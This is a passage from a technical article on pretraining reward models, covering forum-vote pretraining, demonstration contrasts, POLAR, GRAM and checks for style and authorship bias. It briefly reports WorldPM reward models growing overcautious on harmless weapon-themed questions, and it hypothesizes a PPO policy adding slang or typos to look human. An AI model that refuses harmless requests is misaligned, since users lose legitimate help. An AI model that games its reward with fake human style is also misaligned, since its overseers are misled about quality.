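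The other addition was an end token on every text, which improved accuracy both with and without PMP. Without this token, the network scores a text that might still continue, and a few more words can reverse an answer's meaning, as when a recommendation ends with "but only on older versions." Askell and colleagues used the same token in both stages, and a developer who starts from a PMP checkpoint needs to keep the token used in its training.

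### PMP in two assistant pipelines

Anthropic used the method for a full chat assistant the following year. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models with up to 52 billion parameters in three phases:

1. The network learns to predict text.
2. It trains on the Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia mixture, at 0.1 times the learning rate of the first phase.
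3. It trains on human comparisons of the assistant's answers, at 0.01 times that rate.

If the first phase used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, for example, the second would use 1 × 10⁻⁵ and the third 1 × 10⁻⁶. Each phase makes a single pass through its data to limit overfitting. The main dataset for the third phase had 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The team later collected 22,000 more helpfulness comparisons from newer versions of the assistant.

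The policy started from a language model that the team had trained to behave as if a long prompt of sample conversations preceded every request. This model hadn't gone through PMP, so the policy and the reward model had the same text pretraining but were trained differently afterward. The policy's training also included some Stack Exchange questions and top-rated answers.

The largest reward model chose the better answer in 86 percent of HHH-Alignment items, compared with a reported human average of 75 percent. This shows that the whole recipe worked, but Bai and colleagues don't compare it with one that skips PMP. They used 140,000 comparisons, 28 times as many as in the larger of the two settings for which Askell and colleagues describe the trend with model size. If PMP's benefit kept shrinking as comparisons were added, it may have contributed little to the final accuracy.

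Alibaba used the two-stage approach for its Qwen models. According to *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), it started the reward model from a pretrained Qwen model of the same size as the policy, put it through preference model pretraining (PMP), and then tuned it on comparisons of Qwen's answers. The report gives the reward model's accuracy after each stage.

| Test set | After PMP | After tuning | Change |
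|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers from before RLHF | 62.7 | 74.8 | +12.1 |
| Qwen, answers from after RLHF | 61.6 | 69.7 | +8.1 |
| Anthropic helpfulness, base | 76.5 | 74.0 | −2.5 |
| Anthropic helpfulness, online | 65.4 | 64.6 | −0.9 |
| OpenAI summaries | 69.6 | 70.0 | +0.4 |
| Stanford SHP | 60.1 | 60.1 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI PRM800K, math steps | 70.6 | 70.5 | −0.1 |

The Qwen team concludes that the PMP model generalizes well to unfamiliar data. Tuning greatly improved accuracy on Qwen's own answers and hardly changed it on the last three sets, so the reward model kept most of what it had learned in the first stage.

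The claim about unfamiliar data is harder to judge, because the description of the reward model doesn't list the sources of the PMP pairs. If they included Anthropic's published training comparisons, the 76.5 percent would be an ordinary held-out score instead of evidence of transfer. The report also doesn't include a reward model tuned without PMP, so we can't tell from the table whether the first stage raised the final scores.

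By 2024, "preference model pretraining" no longer always meant training on votes. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) uses the term for a stage trained on public preference datasets, which the developers cleaned and selected, before final tuning on their own annotations. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) moves further from raw votes with 40 million preference pairs. People verify some of the labels, and language models guided by those judgments label the rest. This curation takes more work than downloading votes, but it can bring the labels closer to the preferences the reward model needs to learn.

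### Forum preferences at 72 billion parameters

*WorldPM*, by researchers at Alibaba and Fudan University, also uses forum votes, on a larger scale. The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested it without any human tuning.

| Training pairs | Chatbot users' votes | Checkable answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
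| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 85.4 | 74.4 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 63.5 | 64.1 | 84.9 | 73.5 |
| Stack Exchange, math only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

The two filtered rows show results after removing pairs where an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model disagreed with the votes. Filtering made the Quora data usable but did little for Stack Exchange, and the team attributes this difference to Stack Exchange's stricter moderation. Training on the math site alone worked almost as well as training on all of Stack Exchange, so topic variety seems to matter less than the quality of the site's votes.

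The RewardBench score of 84.4 falls between the 76.1 (Bradley–Terry) and 86.5 (regression) that Ahrabian and colleagues got by tuning the chat version of the same model on human-labeled data. The scoring details may differ, but the comparison suggests that a reward model can learn a good deal from votes alone.

For the main runs, the team trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs (about 30 billion tokens). Two answers could form a pair if their net votes differed by any amount, with acceptance counted as one extra upvote. The team trained each model for one pass over the data, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and in batches of 10,000 pairs.

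*WorldPM* says it follows Askell and colleagues' finding that "binary preference modeling" works better than ranking. But it describes ordinary Bradley–Terry training on pairs ordered by votes, which Askell and colleagues call ranked. It doesn't mention GOOD and BAD labels or a text loss. Its results therefore show how ranked PMP scales, and the binarized version could behave differently.

The effect of more forum pairs depended on the kind of test.

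| Kind of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: spotting planted errors, or polished answers that miss the point | Test loss falls | Test loss falls | Test loss falls |
| Objective: six tests of code, math, knowledge and following instructions | No improvement on any | Slight improvement on two, worse on some harder ones | Test loss falls on all six |
| Subjective: judgments by chatbot users, annotators and GPT-4 | No steady fall | No steady fall | No steady fall |

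The team thinks style explains part of the subjective result. Early in training, the models were right on 82 percent of held-out forum pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57 percent of those where the shorter answer had won. Accuracy then rose steadily on the pairs won by the shorter answer and stayed about the same on the others. The models were becoming less dependent on length, which lowers their scores on tests where the judges favor long answers.

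To check this, the researchers added length and formatting to the model's score as separate factors. After this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on users' and annotators' judgments, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's. More training data still didn't help, so length and formatting can't be the whole explanation.

In the 72-billion-parameter run, the training loss dropped suddenly and the gradients spiked after about 12.6 million pairs. The team calls this a "moment of epiphany" and suggests that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. But this was one run, and the drop can't explain the substantial gains that a checkpoint from before it, after only 5 million pairs, already gave when tuned on human preferences.

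### What remains after tuning

The researchers then tuned models with and without the forum stage on three preference datasets, HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and RLHFlow (800,000). The next table shows the average resulting change for each kind of test, in percentage points. The accuracies include the correction for length and formatting, except in the row for raw scores.

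| Kind of test | 7B model: 7,000 pairs | 100,000 | 800,000 | 72B model: 7,000 pairs | 100,000 | 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Objective | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Adversarial, raw scores | +14.7 | +6.8 | +6.9 | +6.3 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Safety | +2.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

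The benefit is usually largest with the smallest dataset, as Askell and colleagues found, but it can persist with much larger datasets than their experiments suggest. With 800,000 pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model still gained 1.6 points on objective tests. The 72-billion-parameter model gained little with the same data, and its adversarial and safety scores fell slightly. The three datasets differ in content and quality as well as size, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of size.

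Policy training normally uses the reward model's output without correcting for style, so the raw scores matter. On the adversarial tests, the added stage raised the 7-billion-parameter model's raw accuracy by 6.9 points, even with 800,000 tuning pairs. Much of that gain seems to come from resistance to attractive formatting and length, which the style correction would otherwise provide.

*WorldPM* also reports one comparison in policy training. The team tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's own preference data, one with the forum stage and one without, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The policy trained with the forum-stage reward model scored higher on all five internal tests, by margins ranging from 1.1 points on open-ended questions to 7.9 on code. On the three public tests, its lead was 2.1 points on Arena Hard and almost nothing on the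 other two. These results are encouraging, but the paper reports only one policy for each reward model, so some of the difference could be chance.

The researchers acknowledge that automatic checks, which are often possible for math and code, now provide much of the feedback on objective tasks. They expect reward models to remain essential for subjective judgments, where the forum stage helped least and adding votes made no clear difference. For these judgments, they recommend better annotation methods over more pretraining data.

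The baseline in these experiments appears to be the base version of Qwen2.5, since the paper adds "Instruct" when it means the chat version. The results therefore may not show whether PMP beats an instruct checkpoint, which also matters to a team choosing a starting checkpoint today. Chat training and forum training may teach some of the same distinctions. If so, the gains in the table would be smaller in a comparison that started from an instruct checkpoint.

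### Timing, popularity and style in the votes

Votes reflect how readers reacted on a particular website, and they depend on more than quality. On Reddit, a joke can get more votes than a careful explanation. An answer posted within minutes of the question can collect votes for years, while a better one posted a month later may get few readers. Votes also move an answer up the page, where more people see it.

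Taking both answers from the same thread removes one of these problems, because a popular question raises the votes of all its answers. Differences in timing, position and the author's reputation remain. A wide vote margin also doesn't guarantee a more useful pair. *WorldPM* grouped its training pairs by the difference in votes. Training on margins of 11 or more gave a higher score than training on margins of 1 or 2 on RewardBench (85.2 versus 79.9), but a lower score on RM-Bench (71.1 versus 75.2).

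The length bias is the easiest to measure before human tuning. Developers can split held-out forum pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer won and compare the model's accuracy on the two groups, as in the 82 and 57 percent above. They can also check whether the model favors length more than the voters did. For example, if the longer answer won 60 percent of the pairs but the model picks it in 70 percent, the model has exaggerated the voters' preference. The *WorldPM* models did this too, though less so as training data and model size grew.

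The same comparison works for timing if the forum data includes posting times. A developer can count how often the earlier answer won and how often the model picks it. The model doesn't receive posting times, but the text can reveal them, as when a late answer refers to earlier ones. A second check is to measure accuracy only on pairs of answers posted within a few hours of each other. If accuracy is much lower on these pairs, the model may have learned to recognize early answers instead of good ones.

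Testing the PMP checkpoint on a few hundred pairs from the intended labelers also helps. With 500 pairs, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of 2.2 points. An accuracy clearly below 50 percent would mean that the forum's preferences oppose the labelers', as in the heavily scrambled symbol rankings, and that tuning would have to undo them. For a binarized checkpoint, the test should score each answer once with each label and compare g(A) with g(B), because the training never compared unlabeled answers.

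Safety needs its own test pairs because most forum questions don't involve refusing dangerous requests. Late in their training on votes, the larger *WorldPM* models got worse at handling harmless questions that sound harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game. The team suspects the models had become too cautious.

If a source fails these checks, filtering it with an existing reward model may help, as it did for Quora, but the new model may copy the filter's preferences. *WorldPM* reports that models trained on the Stack Exchange pairs the filter had rejected scored only 16 to 20 percent on RewardBench, far below chance, so they had learned almost the exact opposite of the filter's judgments. The paper treats this as a reason to keep such pairs, arguing that they reflect real disagreement among people. But the same models scored only 35 to 36 percent on questions with checkable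 answers, which means they chose the wrong answer more often than the right one.

*Yi-Lightning Technical Report* describes a more direct check that doesn't depend on agreement with one filter. The developers trained a separate reward model on each public preference dataset they were considering, tested it on their internal benchmarks, and kept only the datasets whose models scored well. This would work equally well for individual forums. The last check before committing to the stage is to tune two reward models on the same human pairs, one with PMP and one without. It should use the full preference dataset if possible, because a trial on 500 pairs would probably make PMP look more useful than it will be with 100,000.

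## Adding a training stage that contrasts demonstrations with model samples

The forum stage needs text that readers have voted on, which most text lacks. A manual or a worked solution, for example, usually exists in only one version, so there is nothing to rank it against. A stage that contrasts demonstrations with model samples can still use such text, because a language model writes a second version, which is labeled as worse. But this label is based on who wrote each version, so it may be wrong about which is better.

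### Reddit threads against a model's imitations

Askell and colleagues tried this on the 1.1 million Reddit pairs from their forum stage, using a model with 2.7 billion parameters to write the new losers. They trained a reward model on each version of the dataset, then tuned both models on the target tasks. Both versions had the same winners and the same number of pairs, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the losers.

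| Target task | Machine-written text in the task | Effect of machine-written losers |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Every wrong answer | Clearly better |
| Summary comparisons | Many of the summaries | Somewhat better |
| Five sets of moral judgments | None | Better on some, worse on others |

The team suspects that the new pairs help mainly when the target task contains machine-written text, and the table fits that explanation. Machine-written text also makes HellaSwag a poor test of judgment, because a network that only recognizes such text would choose the right continuation without knowing which one makes sense.

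The summary comparisons are better evidence. Many of them pair two machine-written summaries, so detecting machine-written text doesn't help to rank them. Some of the improvement may still come from pairs that include a human-written summary, or from training on more machine-written text. Askell and colleagues conclude that the method deserves more study, partly because it works with almost any good human-written text.

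### What the best possible score measures

The Bradley–Terry loss determines what a network would learn from these pairs with unlimited data. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the demonstration writer gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that the model does. In each pair, the winner is sampled from p and the loser from q.

Take two answers, A and B. They can form a training pair in two ways. Either A is the demonstration and B the sample, which has probability p(A)q(B), or the reverse, which has probability p(B)q(A). Among all the pairs that contain these two answers, A therefore wins this share:

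p(A)q(B) / ( p(A)q(B) + p(B)q(A) )

Dividing the top and bottom by q(A)q(B) gives

( p(A)/q(A) ) / ( p(A)/q(A) + p(B)/q(B) )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with p(y)/q(y) in place of e^r(y). The loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the share, so the best score is

r(y) = log( p(y) / q(y) ) + c

where c is the same for every answer to the prompt. The score measures the evidence that the demonstration's writer, and not the model, wrote the answer.

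The answer more likely to have been written by a person can be the worse one. For example, people may sometimes give a clumsy answer that the model almost never produces, while the model has learned to give a good answer exactly as often as people do.

| | p | q | p/q | Score, with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy human answer | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 | 3.91 |
| Good answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

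The clumsy answer beats the good one with probability 50/51, or 0.98. People give the good answer six times as often as the clumsy one, so a score based on p alone would rank them correctly. The contrast doesn't raise the good answer's score, because the model can write that answer too.

The contrast teaches something about quality when the model makes mistakes that people avoid. If 2 percent of the human answers and 20 percent of the model's contain a certain arithmetic error, and the two sets don't differ in any other way, answers with the error score log(0.02/0.20), or −2.3, and answers without it score log(0.98/0.80), or 0.2. The gap between these scores shrinks as the model improves. If the model imitated people perfectly, p and q would be equal, every answer would get the same score, and the loss would stay at 0.69.

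Differences in style may last longer, and they add up because the log-ratio of an answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. If each token of a human answer is on average about 2 percent more likely under p than under q, a 200-token answer gives roughly 4 points of evidence, more than the 2.5 points that separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones above. A network can therefore sort long texts almost perfectly by small habits of wording, so high accuracy on the pairs used in this stage doesn't show that it has learned to judge content.

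### Using the ratio to rank answers and train policies

In an appendix to their paper, Askell and colleagues describe an experiment that ranked answers by whether a human or a model wrote them. They borrowed an idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to spot the output of another. The team left a third of its pretraining passages unchanged, cut another third partway through and had a 13-billion-parameter model finish them, and had the model write the last third in full. They then trained pretrained language models to label each token as human-written or machine-written.

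These discriminators seemed able to recognize low-quality machine text. But when the team generated 100 answers to each question on a few language benchmarks, ranking the answers by how human they looked gave much worse results than ranking them by the language model's own probabilities.

The team argues that this is the wrong way to use a discriminator. Let P be the probability that the next token in human text is t, and let Q be the language model's probability for t. If human and machine tokens are equally common, an ideal discriminator assigns t a probability D = P/(P + Q) of being human. Then D/(1 − D) equals P/Q, the same ratio as before. Multiplying this ratio by Q recovers P, so the discriminator should correct the language model's probabilities. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the corrected probabilities ranked answers better than the language model's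 original ones.

Policy training with a KL penalty performs a similar multiplication. The policy that earns the most, after paying the penalty, is

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, rearrange this to show that every reward is a log-ratio between two policies:

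r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

If the supervised policy writes the losers, a demonstration contrast gives the score log(p/q), which should move the policy from q toward p. The final probabilities are proportional to q × (p/q)^(1/β), so the policy reaches p only when β is 1.

In the example above, a β of 1 gives the clumsy answer a weight of 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 and the good answer 0.3, which match the writers' probabilities. A β of 0.5 squares the ratio, which raises the clumsy answer's weight to 0.001 × 2,500 = 2.5 and makes the policy about eight times as likely to give it as the good answer. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the exponent would be 50, and the policy would favor the most distinctively human answers almost regardless of anything else.

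A developer could rescale the score to avoid this, but the policy would then at best write like the demonstrators, which is already the aim of supervised fine-tuning. For the policy to write better than they do, the score has to measure quality instead of authorship. The reward model learns to do this from the human preference pairs that come afterward, and the contrastive stage is useful only if it makes that learning easier.

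### POLAR: matching an answer to a reference

Dou and colleagues, at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, developed a contrast in which no author always wins. They call it Policy Discriminative Learning, or POLAR. Training starts from a pretrained InternLM2.5 model with a score head and builds each example in four steps:

1. Take the opening of a document from a pretraining corpus, between 1 and 1,024 tokens long.
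2. Pick two language models at random from a large pool. The first continues the text twice and the second continues it once.
3. Set aside one of the first model's continuations as a reference. The reward model reads the opening, the reference and one candidate, and gives the candidate a score.
4. Train the reward model to score the first model's other continuation above the second model's.

If A₁ and A₂ are the first model's continuations, B is the second model's and x is the opening, the loss is

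−log σ( r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B) )

The pool has 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 checkpoints saved during the training of one more base model. The base models and checkpoints generated 3.56 trillion of the 3.60 trillion tokens, so in this stage the reward model trains almost entirely on ordinary text continuations rather than answers to users. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the stage took 912 GPUs about 175 hours, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 8 GPU-hours for the later tuning on human rankings.

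Training that only contrasts demonstrations with model samples rewards one author's habits on every prompt. In POLAR, whether a model's text is preferred depends on which model wrote the reference. Signs of machine writing don't help either, because models wrote all three continuations. By the reasoning above, the best score is roughly the log of how much more likely the candidate is to come from the reference's author than from another model in the pool. This score still measures authorship, but the developer decides which author to favor by choosing the reference. If the reference is a very good answer, resembling its author's writing should usually be a good sign.

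In the second stage, Dou and colleagues had human annotators rank three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. The prompts come mainly from public preference datasets that already had two answers per prompt, and the team added a third from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3.

The first stage alone taught the 1.8-billion-parameter model little about which answers people prefer. Without this tuning, the model agreed with human rankings 66.3 percent of the time, barely above the 65.5 percent that the team got by converting each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and choosing the answer whose embedding was closer to the reference's. Tuning raised the model's agreement to 74.0 percent.

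The team also reports how the tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored several answers to the question of how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". The reference answer is one sentence giving the correct number, 3.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| The same sentence as the reference | 0.690 |
| A reworded sentence with the correct number | −1.341 |
| Correct letter-by-letter counting, then the correct number | −6.476 |
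| Faulty counting, then the correct number | −9.289 |
| The reference sentence with the wrong number | −9.523 |

The model ranks the correct answers first and scores faulty reasoning lower, so it has learned more than similarity of wording. But its scores still depend heavily on the form of the answer. The two fully correct candidates that differ from the reference are 5.1 points apart, while the candidates with correct and faulty counting are only 2.8 points apart. Training with PPO on these scores would strongly discourage the policy from showing its work whenever the reference is short.

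Across five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, each doubling of size lowered the first-stage loss by about 3 percent. However, that loss measures how well a model recognizes other models' writing, so the trend doesn't show that human preferences become equally easy to learn.

### How much POLAR's first stage contributes

Dou and colleagues trained two simpler reward models on the same human rankings, both without the first stage. One still read the references, while the other had none, like an ordinary reward model. The policy scores below are averages over 20 benchmarks for InternLM3-8B-Instruct, which scored 56.49 before PPO.

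| Reward model | 1.8B: agreement with people | 1.8B: policy score | 7B: agreement with people | 7B: policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage and references | 74.0 | 62.60 | 76.3 | 63.18 |
| References only | 72.6 | 59.45 | 76.5 | 60.76 |
| Neither | 63.3 | 57.60 | 70.8 | 59.73 |

References account for most of the improvement in agreement with people, adding 9.3 points for the smaller model and 5.7 for the larger one. The first stage raises the smaller model's agreement by 1.4 points and lowers the larger model's by 0.2. In policy training, the first stage helps more than references do, adding 3.15 and 2.42 points compared with 1.85 and 1.03. A team that tested only on preference pairs would have concluded that the first stage did not justify the 160,000 GPU-hours it used.

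The first stage improves the policy much more on general chat benchmarks, such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, than on math. It adds 7.1 points on chat with the smaller reward model and 6.2 with the larger, compared with 1.0 and 1.4 on math. The chat benchmarks use language models as judges, and the references for PPO came from GPT-4o, o1 and the two DeepSeek models, so some of the chat gain could come from the policy adopting a style that such judges score highly. The reward model without the first stage had the same references and could also reward that style, but practice at recognizing authors may have made POLAR better at it.

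The references alone don't explain the result. When Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the policy directly on the same references, its average score was 56.44, almost the same as before training. A lucky run is also a less likely explanation because the PPO scores are averages over several random seeds, though the paper doesn't report how much the scores varied between seeds.

The paper's most striking results are harder to interpret. It reports that POLAR-7B raises accuracy from the 54.8 percent of earlier reward models to 81.0 percent on science and technology questions, and from 57.9 to 85.5 percent on creative writing. But the earlier models were trained on different data, ranging from 80,000 curated pairs for the Skywork models to 15 million forum pairs for WorldPM. The team's annotators also created part of the test in the same way as POLAR's tuning data, by ranking three answers to real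 users' questions.

Using references matters even more. On science and technology, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.4 percent without the first stage and 54.8 percent without references, the same as the best earlier model. References therefore account for 22.6 of the 26.2 points. On creative writing, the model scored slightly higher without the first stage, at 86.8 percent.

Dou and colleagues tried giving the earlier models the references in their prompts, and reported whichever setting worked better. But those models had never been trained with references, and adding them often worsened the results. The average for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model fell from 72.4 to 70.6 percent with references. Without them, it was only 1.6 points behind POLAR-1.8B, a much smaller gap than the results for single categories suggest.

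POLAR is therefore more promising as a starting checkpoint for policy training than its preference scores indicate, but every prompt used in PPO needs a reference answer. The team used 1.25 million reference answers, all generated by language models. A project that already has a demonstration for each prompt can use those as references, but one that trains on users' questions as they arrive would have to generate a reference for each.

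### Web documents without model samples

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of authorship by using human text on both sides of each comparison. They call their method reward-based scaling. They cut web pages about math into chunks and split each chunk into a prefix and a suffix. For each prefix, the real suffix is the winner and the suffixes of the other chunks in the batch are the losers. A batch of 32 chunks gives 32 × 31, or 992, comparisons.

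When the reward model trains on them, the formula derived earlier gives a best score of log(p/q), where p is the probability of a suffix after a particular prefix and q is its probability after prefixes in general. This score measures how well the suffix fits the prefix, so it should help a reward model detect when an answer drifts off the question. It should help less with a wrong answer that stays on topic, because a plausible mistake may fit the prompt nearly as well as the correct answer.

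Training used only 11 million tokens. On RewardBench 2, a reward model started from Llama 3.2 3B gained up to 7.7 points overall, 16.1 on math and 5.4 on safety, compared with the same model with an untrained score head. These are peak gains during training, so if the team used the benchmark itself to pick each peak, part of the gain reflects that choice.

The details of the pairs had a large effect:

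| Change | Gain on RewardBench 2, in points |
|---|---|
| Batches of 8, 16 and 32 chunks | 1.0, 6.7 and 7.7 |
| Splits only between sentences | 0.8 |
| Splits anywhere, including within a sentence | 7.7 |
| Lower-quality math pages | 5.3 |
| Higher-quality math pages | 7.7 |

Fan and colleagues think that splitting text anywhere works better because neighboring chunks of the same page can then share a batch. The losers are on the same topic as the winner, so the reward model has to rely on finer differences than topic. Splitting only between sentences meant discarding many chunks and left unrelated passages in each batch. Comparing a demonstration with a model sample would probably also be too easy if the two were on different topics.

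The team also penalized large scores by adding their squares to the loss. This roughly doubled the benefit in one best-of-N test on grade-school math. Without the penalty, the reward model did worse as the number of answers grew and eventually fell below random selection. Noisy labels can produce a few extreme scores, and best-of-N sampling is very likely to find them.

Even so, the finished reward models are much weaker than ones trained on human preferences. The best, from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, scored 57.0 on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues got 73.3 from the same checkpoint with 350,000 preference pairs. The Llama 3.2 3B model scored 36.2, not far above the 25 percent that guessing would give on most of the benchmark.

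Fan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the smaller of their two policies, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. Accuracy on the MATH test rose from 26.8 to 42.0 percent with the trained reward model. But it still rose to 39.9 percent when the reward model was the Qwen checkpoint with an untrained score head, so most of the apparent improvement had nothing to do with the web pairs. The trained reward model beat the untrained one on both tests with both policies, by 0.7 to 2.1 points.

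The paper leaves further tuning on human preferences to future work. Its experiments show that a small amount of ordinary text can teach a score head something useful, but they don't yet show that the result is a better starting checkpoint, since even a few thousand human preference pairs might teach the same things.

### GRAM: answer pairs without a winner

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, drop the contrast altogether. Their reward model is a generative judge that reads two answers and predicts "A" or "B" for the better one. In an extra stage beforehand, the same language model learns to write both answers, one after the other, from the prompt alone:

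loss = −log π( [y₁, y₂] | x )

The data doesn't mark either answer as better, so this stage doesn't teach the model to favor either author. It is meant to familiarize the model with the range of answers a prompt can get before the model has to choose among them. This is close to supervised fine-tuning, except that the model learns from two answers at once and some are bad.

The main experiments start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Both stages use 400,000 pairs from a public preference collection, with the labels hidden in the first. The second stage also uses label smoothing, which treats each label as 90 percent certain. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and widening it further increases the loss.

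| Reward model | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Score head, Bradley–Terry loss | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| Generative judge | 80.0 | 78.8 |
| Generative judge with label smoothing | 80.7 | 79.0 |
| GRAM: extra stage, then label smoothing | 85.1 | 83.6 |

The paper emphasizes gains at 8 billion parameters of 11.0 points over the score head and 5.1 over the ordinary judge. The fairest comparison is with the judge that also had label smoothing, over which the extra stage adds 4.4 points at 8 billion parameters and 4.6 at 3 billion. Both models had already had chat training, so these results are more relevant than *WorldPM*'s to a team with an instruct checkpoint.

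These gains seem to contradict an earlier finding. When Askell and colleagues used only a text loss in their extra stage, it helped no more than skipping the stage. Their text came from forums, however, while GRAM's first stage used the same kind of answers that the judge later had to compare. In a separate experiment with 5,000 labeled summary pairs, Wang, Gan and colleagues varied the 100,000 unlabeled pairs that came first:

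| Unlabeled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| General answers, with summaries removed | 67.4 |
| General answers, including summaries | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

Familiarity with the target material clearly helps, but it can explain only part of the gain, since training on general answers without any summaries still added 10.9 points. Learning to write answers in pairs may also prepare the model to read them in pairs. If so, a reward model with a score head, which reads one answer at a time, might gain less.

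The extra stage also reduced the number of labels needed. After both stages on general data, the judge reached 75.6 percent accuracy with only 3,000 labeled summary pairs, while a reward model trained on all 92,000 reached 77.8 percent.

GRAM suggests a control for any training stage that contrasts demonstrations with model samples. A developer can train one model on the contrast pairs and another on the same texts without labels showing which is better, then tune both on the same human preferences. If the two models end up equally accurate, the benefit came from the extra text, and the labels added only the risk that the model learns to recognize who wrote a text rather than judge its quality.

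### Checking for a detector of machine-written text

That risk is easiest to measure with pairs that people have labeled for quality. The next table gives the expected accuracy of two hypothetical reward models, one that scores quality and one that only detects who wrote an answer.

| Test pairs | Scores quality | Detects authorship |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answer is better than the model's | High | Near 100% |
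| The model's answer is better than the person's | High | Near 0% |
| One model wrote both answers, and one is better | High | Near 50% |

Overall accuracy can hide the difference between a reward model that judges quality and one that only detects authorship. If people wrote the better answer in 70 percent of the pairs, the authorship detector would score 70 percent, which is respectable for a reward model. It would fail on the pairs where the model's answer is better, so these should be scored separately. With 200 such pairs, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a small set is enough to find a serious problem. The summary comparisons are a convenient source of these pairs because OpenAI's labelers often preferred a policy's summary to the one a person had written.

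Pairs in which a single model wrote both responses are closest to what a reward model scores in use. In PPO and best-of-N sampling, every candidate comes from one policy, so detecting human writing does little to help rank them. Askell and colleagues built their code-correctness data this way. They took about 500,000 Python functions, had language models write new versions, ran the tests, and paired correct versions with incorrect ones. They excluded the original human code to keep the task from becoming detection of machine-written text. Where automatic tests exist, developers can use the same method to build pairs for both training and evaluation.

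Another way to separate style from content is to match the style of the two answers. One model can rewrite both the demonstration and the sample, with instructions to keep every fact, and a person can check some of the results. If the reward model's preference for the demonstration disappears after rewriting, style was probably behind it. It also helps to compare how much changes in style and content affect the score. If rewriting a demonstration lowers its score by 3 points but inserting a factual error lowers it by only 0.5, the reward model is six times as sensitive to the change in wording as to the error.

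Length is worth checking separately. A developer can measure accuracy on pairs whose answers differ in length by less than 10 percent, or train a very simple classifier on length and punctuation alone. If the classifier can separate most of the demonstrations from the samples, the network can too, without using their content. Abrupt endings are an especially easy clue, since a sample that reaches its length limit stops mid-sentence. Dou and colleagues trimmed incomplete endings and cut repeated passages from their samples, but deliberately left signs of each model's tendency to repeat itself. Leaving those signs makes sense when the goal is to recognize the model, but in a demonstration contrast they would reveal which answer is the rejected sample.

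Developers should also test the network with losing samples from at least one generator that was not used in training. If accuracy is 95 percent against the original generator and 60 percent against the new one, the network has learned traits specific to the original. High accuracy against both is less informative, because the network may have learned traits that most language models share. Training with several generators reduces the network's reliance on the traits of any one generator, but not on these shared traits.

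These checks are worth repeating after tuning on human preferences. If language models wrote both answers in every tuning pair, the labels may do little to correct a preference for human writing, and the bias can remain without affecting accuracy on similar pairs. A policy trained with PPO against a reward model that was first trained to contrast Reddit text with model samples might then learn to add slang, typing errors or stories about what "happened to me last week," because these make an answer look more human.

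## Checking what the reward model has inherited

When the starting checkpoint is a detector of machine-written text, the developer already knows what preference to suspect. A reward model can also inherit preferences that nobody thought to test for, and a good benchmark score doesn't rule them out. These could come from the preference data or from the starting checkpoint. To tell which, a developer can train reward models from different checkpoints on the same data and see where they disagree.

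### Scoring every possible one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten public reward models using a method called exhaustive token search. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. Sorting the scores gives a complete ranking, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which answers will be interesting.

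The same developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, starting one from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

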